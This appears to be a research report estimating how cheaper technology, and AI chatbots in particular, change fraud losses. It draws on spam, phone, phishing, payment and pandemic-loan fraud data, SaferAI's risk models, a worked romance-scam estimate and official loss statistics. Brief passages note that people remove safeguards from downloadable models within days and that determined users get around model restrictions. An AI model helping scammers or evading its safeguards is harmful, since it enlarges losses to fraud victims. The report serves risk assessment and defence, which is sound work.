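Spam filters offset much of the savings. In test accounts, Gmail delivered only 0.00683% of the pharmacy emails to the inbox, or about one in 14,600, and Hotmail delivered none. At 8 cents per thousand emails, reaching one Gmail inbox cost about $1.17, more than the price of a letter. The test was small, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection.

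The United States received the most spam but had the lowest response rate of the countries compared, while India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. Kanich and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to filter quality and how well people had learned to recognise spam, because countries that responded strongly to one message also responded strongly to quite different ones. An offender who uses AI to write in a neglected language might also reach people with weaker filters.

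Spammers responded to filters by automatically varying the wording of each message and sending more messages. By 2008, they were sending an estimated 120 billion a day. Part of this growth was an attempt to make up for blocked messages, so measuring harm by the number of messages sent would have greatly overestimated it.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, roughly a hundred times as much. Much of the $200 million paid for real goods. A technology can therefore harm society a lot while adding little to what offenders take from victims.

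Spam made up 80% to 90% of all email for several years, and Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) reports signs that it began to decline in 2012.

### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control systems of six major botnets. This briefly made spamming much more expensive. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, reports that volume fell by 70%. Spam volume had returned to its earlier level by the second half of the following March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

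Spam grew by an average of 1.2% a day in the first quarter of 2009, enough to almost triple it in three months. Google suspected that spammers were trying to avoid another such shutdown, either by building sturdier botnets that sent less spam or by running their botnets below capacity to avoid exposing a new host. The shutdown raised spammers' costs for about four months and probably taught them to be more careful.

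Total spam fell by a larger percentage than spam that could have reached anyone. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider rejected as many as 900,000 emails a day before the shutdown because the addresses did not exist, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Spam from blacklisted computers also fell by a larger percentage than total spam. Simple checks already caught a disproportionate share of the spam that disappeared, so losses probably fell by less than 70%. Neither Google nor Clayton measured sales.

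### Cheaper phone calls

Internet telephony made calls cheaper and let software place them in bulk, often with a false number on the recipient's screen. Cheaper calls also made one kind of fraud less attractive. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) puts the worldwide cost of telecoms fraud at $40 billion in 2012 and $29.2 billion in 2017. Much of the 2012 total was unpaid bills, but $4.96 billion came from criminals who broke into companies' switchboards, often to resell long-distance calls to expatriates. Once expatriates could call home cheaply, stolen calls were worth less. Criminals turned mainly to running up charges on premium-rate numbers, and switchboard fraud fell to $3.88 billion in 2017. Internet telephony had lowered both c and L, the sum at stake, in the profit equation.

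For scams that target a person's savings, cheaper calls lower c and leave L unchanged. Clayton lists tech support scams, in which a caller pretends to fix the victim's computer, among the crimes that were growing very rapidly. Cheap calls probably contributed to that growth. Automated calls saved scammers from dialling and from speaking to people who hung up at once, but a person still had to persuade everyone who stayed on the line.

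The United States responded with call authentication, which large phone companies had to adopt by mid-2021. The phone company where a call originates attaches a digital signature indicating whether the caller has the right to use the number shown. This makes it harder to imitate a bank's number and easier to trace a call. However, a scammer can get a valid signature by renting a genuine number, and the signature can be lost when a call passes through older equipment.

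To estimate how much money caller ID authentication saved, a study could compare losses among customers of phone companies that adopted it early with losses among customers of those that adopted it late. This would be better than counting automated calls before and after 2021, because many automated calls are legitimate, such as appointment reminders, and scammers may have switched to text messages.

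### Phishing kits

A phishing kit is a package of ready-made web pages that imitate a bank or another company. Suppose a fake site takes 20 hours to build at $20 an hour, and a kit costs $50. The kit cuts the cost of the site by almost 90%. But if the rest of the campaign costs $2,000, the total falls only from $2,400 to $2,050, or about 15%.

Phishing kits matter more to people who could not have built a site themselves. They still have to get their messages past filters and empty the accounts. If a shortage of money mules limited how much thieves could take, as Florêncio and Herley argued, kits would mostly have added to a surplus of stolen passwords. Some free kits also secretly send the stolen details to the kit's writer. Two criminals then have the same password, but only one can take the money, so the number of phishers can rise faster than losses.

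Phishing kits also help defenders, because many fake sites share the same files and a filter that recognises one copy may catch the others. The kits' effect on losses is hard to separate from the effect of browser warnings and one-time login codes, which spread in the same years.

### Instant payments in the UK

In May 2008, British banks launched Faster Payments, which moves money between accounts almost immediately, whereas ordinary transfers had typically taken three working days. This did little to reduce what a scammer spent on an attempt, but it took away most of the time banks had to stop a suspicious transfer. It should therefore have lowered b, the chance that the payment is stopped, in the profit equation.

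The recorded rise in scams that exploit these payments came much later. In authorised push payment fraud, a scammer tricks the account holder into making the transfer. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that losses from this fraud rose 29%, from £354 million in 2018 to £456 million in 2019. Payments were no faster in 2019 than in 2018, so speed alone can't explain the increase. We also can't compare these losses well with those from before 2008, because banks did not start counting them systematically until 2017.

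Banks did better against unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's permission. They stopped about two-thirds of it by value in 2018, according to Information Security Buzz's *UK Finance 2018 Fraud Statistics* (2019). Attempted fraud, counting both the sums stopped and the sums lost, grew by about 5%, from about £2.5 billion in 2018 to about £2.6 billion in 2019, while losses fell by 2%.

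Criminals seem to have turned to authorised fraud, which banks found harder to block. It made up about 30% of recorded losses in 2018 and 36% in the first half of 2020, based on figures in UK Finance's *Half year fraud update 2020* (2020). Total losses then rose by 30% over the following year, and UK Finance's *2021 Half Year Fraud Update* (2021) describes criminals as concentrating on authorised fraud. The pandemic is another possible cause, as scammers had already turned to online schemes, including auction listings for nonexistent hot tubs.

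Faster payments probably made authorised fraud more profitable, and better security elsewhere probably pushed criminals towards it. These figures cannot show how much each contributed.

### Pandemic loans

The Paycheck Protection Program, a US relief scheme for businesses, provides the closest thing to a measured effect of removing checks on applicants. The government guaranteed $793 billion in loans and forgave those that met its conditions. Private lenders processed the applications and earned $36.2 billion in fees, according to CFO Dive. The scheme did not require robust verification because businesses needed money urgently. Like the Swedish shops that accepted guaranteed cheques, lenders had little to lose from fraud.

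Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for four signs of false information:

- an unregistered business
- several businesses at one home address
- implausibly high pay per employee
- a number of jobs that conflicted with the borrower's application to another government scheme

The researchers then checked the results against seven more measures. Suspicious loans consistently clustered at certain fintech lenders, which are technology companies that lend online. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that fintech loans were three times as likely as bank loans to show red flags. BankBeat reports that they were nearly five times as likely to be "highly suspicious."

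Early in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), about 10% of fintech loans had signs of possible fraud, and by the end more than 40% did, according to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. Fintechs' share of the loans also grew, from less than 4% in the first wave (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by BankBeat) to more than 70% by April 2021 (a 2021 draft by Griffin and colleagues). Multiplying the two shares suggests that suspicious fintech loans rose from about 0.4% of all new loans to about 28%, or roughly 70-fold. This estimate is approximate because the market share figures come from different sources, which may define fintechs differently.

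The draft counted about 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion, almost a tenth of the money lent. Some of those borrowers may have been honest people with poor records, and some successful frauds would have shown none of the warning signs.

Fraud could grow this much because the lender's check was almost the only thing that could stop a false application. An applicant did not have to get past a spam filter or persuade a victim, and the money could arrive in the applicant's own bank account.

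The main objection is that fintechs had different customers. Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program* reports that more than 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% for fintechs. One in four Black-owned businesses applied through a fintech. Lenders know less about new customers, and very small firms may have incomplete paperwork, so fintechs might have had more suspicious loans even if they checked applications as carefully as banks did.

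That would not easily explain why some fintechs had far more suspicious loans than others. Griffin told American Banker that these differences suggest lenders' practices played a big role. But fraudsters could also have sought out the most careless lenders. If so, part of the gap reflects fraudsters moving between lenders, much as a scammer can switch to a less protected AI model. Closing one careless lender would then prevent less fraud than that lender had let through.

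The rise over time fits the idea that people respond slowly when an obstacle disappears because they first have to hear about it. But the scheme's rules and applicants also changed between rounds, so word of mouth may explain only part of the increase.

### What stayed level

Anyone looking for technologies that made fraud cheaper will mostly find the notorious ones, because few people would have written about a technology that cut fraudsters' costs without much consequence.

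A team led by the computer scientist Ross Anderson partly avoided this problem by measuring a broad range of crimes twice. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) divided the costs among traditional crimes that had moved online, older crimes that computers had transformed, and new crimes. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the exercise after smartphones had replaced computers as most people's main device, social networks had spread almost everywhere, and many services had moved to the cloud.

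As before, tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud and similar offences cost tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes cost tens of cents.

Payment fraud more than doubled in value between the two studies, but people were also making far more payments, and fraud fell slightly as a share of the total. Attributing the whole increase to cheaper technology would therefore have been badly wrong. Estimates of AI's effect need the same adjustment for payment growth. If payments grow by 30%, a baseline of $100 million in losses should probably grow to about $130 million before any effect of AI is counted.

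*The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a summary on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, lists some crimes that did grow much faster, including business email compromise, authorised push payment fraud, travel fraud and crimes involving cryptocurrency. It also reports declines in the sale of patent-infringing medicines and pirated software, both of which spammers once advertised.

Business email compromise shows how much a trend can depend on its starting point. Clayton gives these figures from complaints to the FBI.

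| Year | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | $226 million | $94,000 |
| 2015 | 7,837 | $246 million | $31,000 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $361 million | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $676 million | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1,298 million | $64,000 |

From 2015 to 2018, complaints rose 2.6-fold and losses 5.3-fold. From 2014 to 2018, complaints rose 8.4-fold and losses 5.7-fold, which seems to fit the idea that losses grow more slowly than the number of frauds. But 2015 is probably the better starting point, because complaints tripled that year while losses barely moved, and a change in reporting or counting is a likely explanation. Email was already almost free by 2015, so the later growth presumably came from offenders getting better at choosing companies and persuading employees, or from more offenders trying.

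The two studies by Anderson and colleagues are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. A category that costs "tens of cents" could grow several times over and stay in that range. The second study also added crimes that had become significant since the first, so a list fixed at the time of the first would have missed some of the growth.

Defences may also have kept losses down. Anderson and colleagues estimate that protection against the transformed and new crimes cost each citizen tens of dollars, far more than the new crimes themselves did. They argue for spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching offenders. Clayton lists police budgets among the things that had not changed since 2012, so a surge in law enforcement is unlikely to explain the stable pattern.

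### How strongly takings responded to cost

If a fall in cost from c₀ to c₁ changes losses from L₀ to L₁, the implied elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(L_1/L_0)}{\ln(c_1/c_0)}$$

where L now means total losses. Spam is the only one of these cases with a usable figure for cost. Compared with the cheapest letters, the price of a message fell by a factor of 3,125. Nobody knows how much spammers would have taken in if they'd had to use the post, so the next table tries three guesses. Each compares the guess with the $200 million that Rao and Reiley estimate for email.

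| Yearly takings at postal prices | Rise to $200 million | Implied elasticity | Effect of a further 90% cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | × 2 | −0.09 | 22% more |
| $20 million | × 10 | −0.29 | 93% more |
| $2 million | × 100 | −0.57 | 3.7 times as much |

Even if email multiplied takings a hundredfold, costs fell by a far larger factor. Attempts grew much more than takings did. Spammers sent about 44 trillion emails a year at the 2008 rate. If they would have sent a billion letters a year at postal prices, the elasticity of attempts is about −1.3, more than twice the largest value in the table.

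Takings may respond less to cost than the table suggests, because some of the increase came from enormous growth in the number of people with email, not from cheaper messages. But the calculation also includes the effect of filters, which held takings down, so takings from a fraud with weaker defences could respond more strongly.

For an AI system that only writes or sends bulk messages, a reasonable working value for the elasticity of fraud losses with respect to the cost of sending a message is −0.3, with a range of −0.1 to −0.6. This value already includes changes in the number of attempts and in their success, so multiplying it by separate estimates of either would count those changes twice.

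The other cases do not provide an elasticity. The rise in spam after McColo concerns only attempts, and the British figures start too late. The pandemic loan data do not show how much the missing checks would have cost fraudsters. The threefold to fivefold difference between lenders gives a rough idea of what can happen when almost the only obstacle disappears, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of making one of six stages cheaper.

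### Replacing the conversation

Most of these technologies made it cheaper to contact people or move money. AI can also answer doubts and build trust, which is skilled work that people still had to do when email and calls became cheap. The spam figures could be far too low for frauds that depend on that work.

They could be about right for frauds that involve no conversation. Customers could order from Storm's fake pharmacy without talking to anyone, yet 347.6 million emails produced only 28 attempted purchases. A chatbot would have had very few people to talk to. Spam filters and a lack of interest limited sales, and cheaper labour would not have changed either.

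Romance scams, fake investments and business email compromise are different because the fraudster still has most of the work to do after the victim replies. Business email compromise and authorised push payment fraud, in which persuasion matters most, were already among the fastest-growing crimes before chatbots could help. Banks have been less successful at stopping payments that customers make themselves, so a cheaper way to persuade customers would increase the kind of fraud that defenders already find hardest to control.

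Filters are also less suited to conversations. An email filter can learn from millions of similar messages, whereas a scammer who moves the victim to a private chat sends a few ordinary-looking messages at a time. Storm already gave every email a different text, but a bulk campaign still had to send a huge number of emails from computers that ended up on blacklists. Of the infected machines that reported to the researchers' relays, 81% appeared on one such list. An AI agent that talks to 50 people from an ordinary account would not reveal itself through high volume or a blacklisted computer.

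Defenders can adapt here too, for example by using AI to warn people during a suspicious conversation or to waste scammers' time. That will probably take a while, as it did with spam. Cheaper conversation could therefore increase losses most in the first few years, before those defences are in place, and a study done then would overstate the long-run effect.

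## Combining the measurements into an estimate

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has come closest to combining numbers like these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as one of the field's two main approaches. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, one of which is a fraud.

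### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

SaferAI calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. This is nearly the same as the earlier formula for victims' losses, except that blocked payments count as failed attempts. The baseline values come from threat reports, news coverage and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely.

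To connect these factors to what AI can do, SaferAI chose two tests of hacking skill: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that researchers had reported for rewards. It then asked security experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their answers, then estimated again.

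SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model answer as five different specialists.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers. Each run draws a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. The simulation repeats this many times with different experts, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the total is.

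In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was for phishing, where an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 breaks into a small company's email and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The simulated experts thought AI would help the amateur write tailored emails and research targets. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that pull up an average.

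The phishing result is weak evidence about the size of the increase. SaferAI had no benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), so the simulated experts had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking. Their estimates may also be too low. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, a ransomware attack on a small company, the humans predicted a much larger increase in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and publishes them so that others can correct them.

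### What the experts found hard to judge

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on probabilities, on average, but up to 70% lower on quantities.

The experts' discussion of ransomware suggests another reason. Some thought AI would bring in few new attackers, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is getting accepted. One gang, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. The experts agreed that AI could save a lot of technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want to attempt many more attacks if doing so attracted attention. According to the summary of the discussion, this was hard to take into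 account.

Security experts know how long an attack takes to prepare, but they have no special knowledge of how many more people would try one if it became easier. Deterrence economics studies this question. Records of how offenders spend their time give an upper limit on the number of attempts, and elasticities suggest how much attempts would change if the risk changed. A study of a new obstacle could measure the combined response of existing offenders and newcomers. In the invented example of a payee-name check, a saving of $30 per attempt led to 40% to 95% more attempts. A real figure of this kind could replace the experts' guesses about both groups.

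Deterrence economics also requires data on costs, which SaferAI emphasizes less. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the likelihood of each step because likelihoods apply to more kinds of risk. But a chatbot that persuades no better than a person can still make each attempt much cheaper. In SaferAI's formula, that saving can only appear in the number of attackers and attempts, which its experts found hardest to estimate.

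### A worked estimate

Suppose romance scams cost victims $100 million a year when scammers type their own messages. A chatbot then becomes available that can handle most of the conversation. We want to estimate yearly losses a few years later, after offenders and banks have had time to react. All the inputs below are illustrative, though earlier evidence and examples help limit some of them.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
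|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per offender | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| Success per attempt | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Entry (number of offenders) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Payments not stopped | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Crowding | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Product** | **0.66** | **1.34** | **5.0** |

**Attempts per offender.** A group that spends 60% of its time on conversation can complete 1.92 times as many frauds if a chatbot cuts that time by 80%. In the high case, every scammer adopts the chatbot and spends all the saved time on more fraud. In the central case, half of scammers do this, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.92, or 1.46. In the low case, half adopt the chatbot, but a shortage of mule accounts limits them to 20% more fraud, so the average rises by 10%.

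The 60% is invented. The one real figure comes from the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues studied, where 87% of staff found victims and built up their trust. If AI cut that work by 80%, the ceiling would rise from 1.92 to 3.3, the central estimate to about 2.0 and the high estimate to about 8.5. But operations that use trafficked labour have less reason to automate, so the lower ceiling seems a better starting point for romance scams as a whole, though it could easily be wrong.

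**Success per attempt.** The low case keeps the earlier assumption that AI is as persuasive as a practised scammer. In the central case, scammers who adopt the chatbot become 15% more successful. They make about two-thirds of all attempts, so the average success rate rises by 10%. The high case assumes a 30% improvement for all scammers, well below the difference in the week-long WhatsApp experiment, which had a weak human comparison.

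**Entry.** In the earlier example of a fraud that required good English and a mule account, a chatbot doubled the number of people able to commit it. The high case assumes that everyone who gained the ability starts committing the fraud, the central case that a quarter do, and the low case that none do. This factor weights newcomers by how many attempts they make, so two people who each make half the usual number count as one offender.

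Banks initially stop 25% of fraudulent payments. In the central case, they respond to the extra fraud by stopping 37.5%, so the share that gets through falls from 75% to 62.5%, a ratio of 0.83. In the low case they stop about 44%, and in the high case they still stop 25%.

Crowding reduces what each scam attempt brings in, because more scammers are approaching the same people. The central and low cases assume a 20% reduction. The high case assumes none, which would require a large supply of people whom scammers have not yet approached.

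The estimate holds the average sum each victim sends constant, except for any fall included in crowding. It has no separate factor for the risk of being caught, because at the working elasticity, halving or doubling that risk would change attempts by only about 7%.

The central estimate is therefore

$$U = 1.46 \times 1.10 \times 1.25 \times 0.83 \times 0.80 \approx 1.34$$

With the unrounded value for payments, losses rise from $100 million to $134 million, so the AI uplift is $34 million a year. In the high case, losses reach about $500 million. In the low case, they fall to $66 million even though the chatbot helps each scammer, because better bank checks and competition for victims reduce losses more than the extra attempts increase them.

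An analyst estimating how much fraud a new model adds should usually set the factors for attempts, success and entry closer to 1, because many scammers already use an older model.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table shows how the estimate changes when one factor varies and the others stay at their central values. The last column gives each factor's share of the distance between the low and high cases. Because the factors are multiplied together, this distance is measured in logarithms so that the shares add up to 100%.

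| Factor | Losses at its low value | Losses at its high value | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $107 million | $214 million | 34% |
| Attempts per offender | $101 million | $176 million | 28% |
| Payments not stopped | $120 million | $161 million | 14% |
| Success per attempt | $122 million | $158 million | 13% |
| Crowding | $134 million | $167 million | 11% |

Entry and attempts account for more than 60% of the spread, while success, which most experiments on AI and fraud measure, accounts for 13%. The high estimate is now about 7.6 times the low one. A perfect experiment on persuasion would reduce that ratio to almost six. Knowing the true value of entry would reduce it to less than four.

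These shares depend on the ranges, and someone who thinks a threefold improvement in persuasion is plausible would get a different ranking. Entry would still matter a great deal, because little evidence rules out either no newcomers or twice as many offenders.

### Factors that move together

The low case is flawed because it assumes crowding as severe as in the central case, even though total attempts rise by only 10%, compared with 83% in the central case. The high case has the opposite problem because it assumes no crowding even though attempts almost quadruple.

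A simple correction is to make crowding depend on the total number of attempts. If V is the ratio of total attempts with AI to total attempts without it, the curve

$$\text{crowding} = V^{-0.37}$$

gives 0.80 in the central case, as before. It gives about 0.96 in the low case and 0.61 in the high case. The bank response can follow a similar curve, so that banks tighten their checks more when they face more fraud.

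| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every factor set separately | 0.66 | 1.34 | 5.0 |
| Crowding depends on attempts | 0.80 | 1.34 | 3.0 |
| Crowding and bank checks both respond | 1.04 | 1.34 | 2.0 |

The last row is less precise than it looks, because both curves pass through central values that were guesses. Banks may also react slowly, or improve their checks for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, a fivefold rise is hard to sustain once these reactions are included, and is more plausible as a temporary surge before banks adapt and scammers use up the easiest victims.

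Other links widen the range. Attempts and entry both depend on profit, so if one is unexpectedly high, the other probably is too. A simulation that picks the two values independently will seldom pick two high ones, so it will understate the chance of an extreme result. With the ranges in the first table, independent picks would give a plausible range of very roughly 0.9 to 2.5. If attempts and entry rise and fall together, the range widens to about 0.8 to 3.0.

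SaferAI treats the factors in its models as independent and defences as fixed. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic objected that attacks could multiply once they became profitable, and that defenders would spend more once they were losing too much. The critic suggested asking experts directly for the total damage, since they could allow for such reactions. SaferAI agreed that its models miss these effects, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and often interpret a broad question differently from one another. A single total also doesn't show which factor is responsible. SaferAI could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link.

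The critic is right that a precise answer to a narrow question helps little if the model leaves out something that could change the total several times over. But asking experts for the total doesn't remove the problem, because nobody can check how they allowed for entry or crowding. For fraud, it seems better to model the main reactions explicitly, even if crudely, and compare the result with direct estimates of the total. SaferAI hopes to use both approaches.

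*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes defences from the start. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In its phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends both on how well AI writes and on how well the company filters its email. Researchers can update the network when evidence about either changes. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they leave out how defenders respond.

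The phishing example stops when someone opens the email, so it would need several more steps to estimate losses. Jackson and colleagues also conclude there is no standard way to turn a model's test results into probabilities. A network can organise the evidence on fraud and show the links, but someone still has to measure how strong those links are.

### Counting an effect twice

Multiplying factors makes it easy to count the same effect twice. Suppose a study finds that the savings from using a chatbot lead to 95% more fraud attempts, including those by newcomers. That figure already includes the factors for attempts and entry. An analyst who also multiplied the central estimate by 1.95 would turn a 34% rise into a 161% rise.

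The elasticity from bulk email also covers several factors, so it can be used as a separate check on the product but not as another factor in it.

Crowding and success also overlap, because either could include the drop in success rate when scammers pursue less promising people. An analyst should count that drop only once. In the worked estimate, success means the chance of persuading the same kind of person as before, and crowding covers the change in who scammers approach.

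SaferAI has a useful rule for preparatory steps that an attacker can do well or badly but cannot fail. It often gives such a step a success rate of 100% and counts the step's quality in later steps. In a romance scam, better research on a target would count only through its effect on whether the target pays.

### Leaving out adoption

A laboratory study measures the effect of using AI, but losses also depend on how many offenders use it. If everyone adopted the chatbot, the factor for attempts in the central estimate would be 1.92 and losses would rise by 76% instead of 34%, even with no further gain in persuasion.

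The estimate depends on the share of attempts made by adopters, not the share of scammers who adopt. If a tenth of scammers make 60% of all attempts, and only they adopt the chatbot, average attempts would rise by about 55%. Using the share of scammers instead would give a rise of only 9%.

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests tracking discussion of AI on criminal forums and changes in the labour market for fraud. The labour market is probably the better guide, because people can talk about AI without using it. If an operation stops recruiting people to type messages while its output grows, it has probably automated some of the work. If the number of small operations also grows, new fraudsters may be entering the market.

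Safeguards also affect adoption. SaferAI assumes that attackers can use everything a model is capable of, because determined users can often get around its restrictions. It suggests adding a factor for access if safeguards improve. For romance scams, that factor should account for scammers switching between models.

### Holding defences fixed

If banks did not respond at all, the central estimate would be 1.61 instead of 1.34. Ignoring their response would raise the predicted uplift from $34 million to $61 million. To cancel the rise completely, banks would have to stop about 53% of payments, up from 25% at the start.

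The estimate should include only the improvement in fraud prevention that AI causes. Suppose banks would have raised the share of fraud they stop from 25% to 30% anyway, because of new refund rules. The baseline share that gets through is then 70%, not 75%, and the factor becomes 0.625/0.70, or 0.89. The uplift ratio rises to 1.43 because losses with AI stay the same, while baseline losses without AI fall from $100 million to about $93 million.

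Banks can also use AI to defend against fraud. An estimate for AI as a whole should include this, but a company estimating what its new chatbot adds should include only the changes in defence that result from releasing it.

### A forecast that scams will double

Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026) make a bolder prediction in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, written for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that advises banks. They estimate that the cost of running scams and fraud "could fall by 90% or more" once AI agents can run scams from start to finish, and that successful scams and frauds could then at least double. They expect criminals to have suitable agents within about two years, because downloadable models usually catch up with the best models in six to 12 months and people remove the downloadable models' safeguards within days.

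They do not explain how they got either number, but the two together imply an elasticity:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 0.1} \approx -0.30$$

A 1% fall in cost would thus lead to about 0.3% more successful scams. This matches the working elasticity of −0.3 from bulk email, which had a range of −0.1 to −0.6. Across that range, a 90% fall in cost would increase losses by 26% to 300%, so a doubling of losses is well within the estimate.

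The match is weaker support than it looks. The email figure was partly a guess, and it covers only the cost of sending a message. BCG's figures are both minimums, so they don't determine a single elasticity. It would be about −0.15 if costs fell by 99% and scams doubled, and about −0.48 if costs fell by 90% and scams tripled.

Herley's model of how scammers choose whom to pursue is a better comparison because it includes the cost of conversation. In the earlier example, a 90% fall in that cost raised the number of victims 2.4-fold, somewhat more than BCG's minimum. But in the example of phishers competing for the same victims, a fall in the cost of an hour from $80 to $8 would cut the total stolen by more than half. A doubling is therefore plausible for scams that labour costs have kept rare, such as long romance scams, but much less plausible for frauds that already reach almost everyone.

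The same elasticity provides a check on the central estimate. The chatbot in the worked example cuts the labour for each fraud by 48%. With an elasticity of −0.3, losses would rise by about 22% if everyone adopted it and by about 11% if half did. The central estimate of 34% is about three times the half-adoption figure. Either its assumptions about attempts and entry are too high, or frauds that depend on conversation respond more strongly to cost than spam did. The second explanation is credible because filters stopped most spam before anyone read it, but nobody has measured the response for romance scams.

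Wesselink and colleagues recommend that banks use their earlier access to the best models to improve detection, and prepare temporary payment holds for surges in fraud. They do not say whether the predicted doubling of successful scams already accounts for these measures. If it doesn't, and banks respond as in the central case, successful scams would rise by about 67% instead of 100%.

They also think that easier scams could attract thousands of new scammers. Criminals are thought to hold hundreds of thousands of people in scam compounds, so a few thousand newcomers would raise the number of offenders by only a few per cent. But one person running a large group of AI agents could make as many attempts as a whole team of typists. Most of the growth that BCG predicts could then come from more attempts per offender, which a count of new scammers would miss.

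## Checking the estimate against recorded fraud

In the worked estimate, romance-scam losses were 34% higher with a chatbot than without one. Official figures can't confirm that number, but an analyst who knows what each figure includes can use them to show that some values are much less plausible than others.

### What the FBI's AI label measures

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints labelled "AI Related" made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses. Total losses rose by 26% that year, or about $4.3 billion. The $893 million in labelled losses equals about a fifth of that rise, but AI did not necessarily cause that share of it, because the FBI did not record the label in 2024 and similar frauds may have taken just as much in 2024.

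Any mention of AI is enough for the label, so it would include a victim who paid for an imaginary "AI trading program" that a person had advertised without using a chatbot. Investment fraud, where AI is a popular sales pitch, accounts for 71% of the labelled losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, says in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI could make for customers.

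The label also misses any AI that victims did not notice. If we ignore the false labels, the uplift is

$$\text{uplift} = \text{labelled losses} \times \frac{\text{share of AI-assisted losses that AI caused}}{\text{share of AI-assisted losses with the label}}$$

The uplift could be larger or smaller than the $893 million in labelled losses. If 10% of AI-assisted losses have the label and 20% would not have occurred without AI, the uplift is about $1.8 billion, twice the labelled losses. If half have the label and only 10% would not have occurred without AI, the uplift is $179 million, a fifth of the labelled losses.

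Total losses don't settle the matter either, because they were growing quickly before chatbots could have helped. They grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by about 27% a year in the three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger in the later period ($3.5 billion, compared with $3.1 billion), and the pandemic may have inflated the earlier growth. Neither the growth rate nor the dollar increase shows an obvious jump after ChatGPT's release.

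### Why American totals disagree

The FTC counted $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, about 27% more than the $12.5 billion in 2024, though elsewhere it gives the rise as about 25%. This total can't be added to the FBI's without double counting, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

Surveys also reach people who never complained. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that 15.1 million American adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. Javelin's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026) estimates that about 18 million people lost only $10.7 billion, down 45% from $19.5 billion in 2024.

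| Source | What it counts | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints of internet crime, including from businesses | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| FTC | Fraud reports from consumers | $15.9 billion | +27% |
| Gallup | Adults who say a scammer deceived them into losing money | $68 billion | No comparison |
| Javelin | Adults who say they were victims of a scam | $10.7 billion | −45% |

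The two surveys roughly agree on the number of victims but not on the average loss, which is about $4,500 in Gallup's national estimate and $579 in Javelin's. Javelin's average is close to Gallup's median of $500. Across all the scams in Gallup's survey, including those against other members of a household, the mean loss was $5,578, but three-quarters of victims lost about $2,000 or less. The top quarter of victims therefore lost at least 88% of the money.

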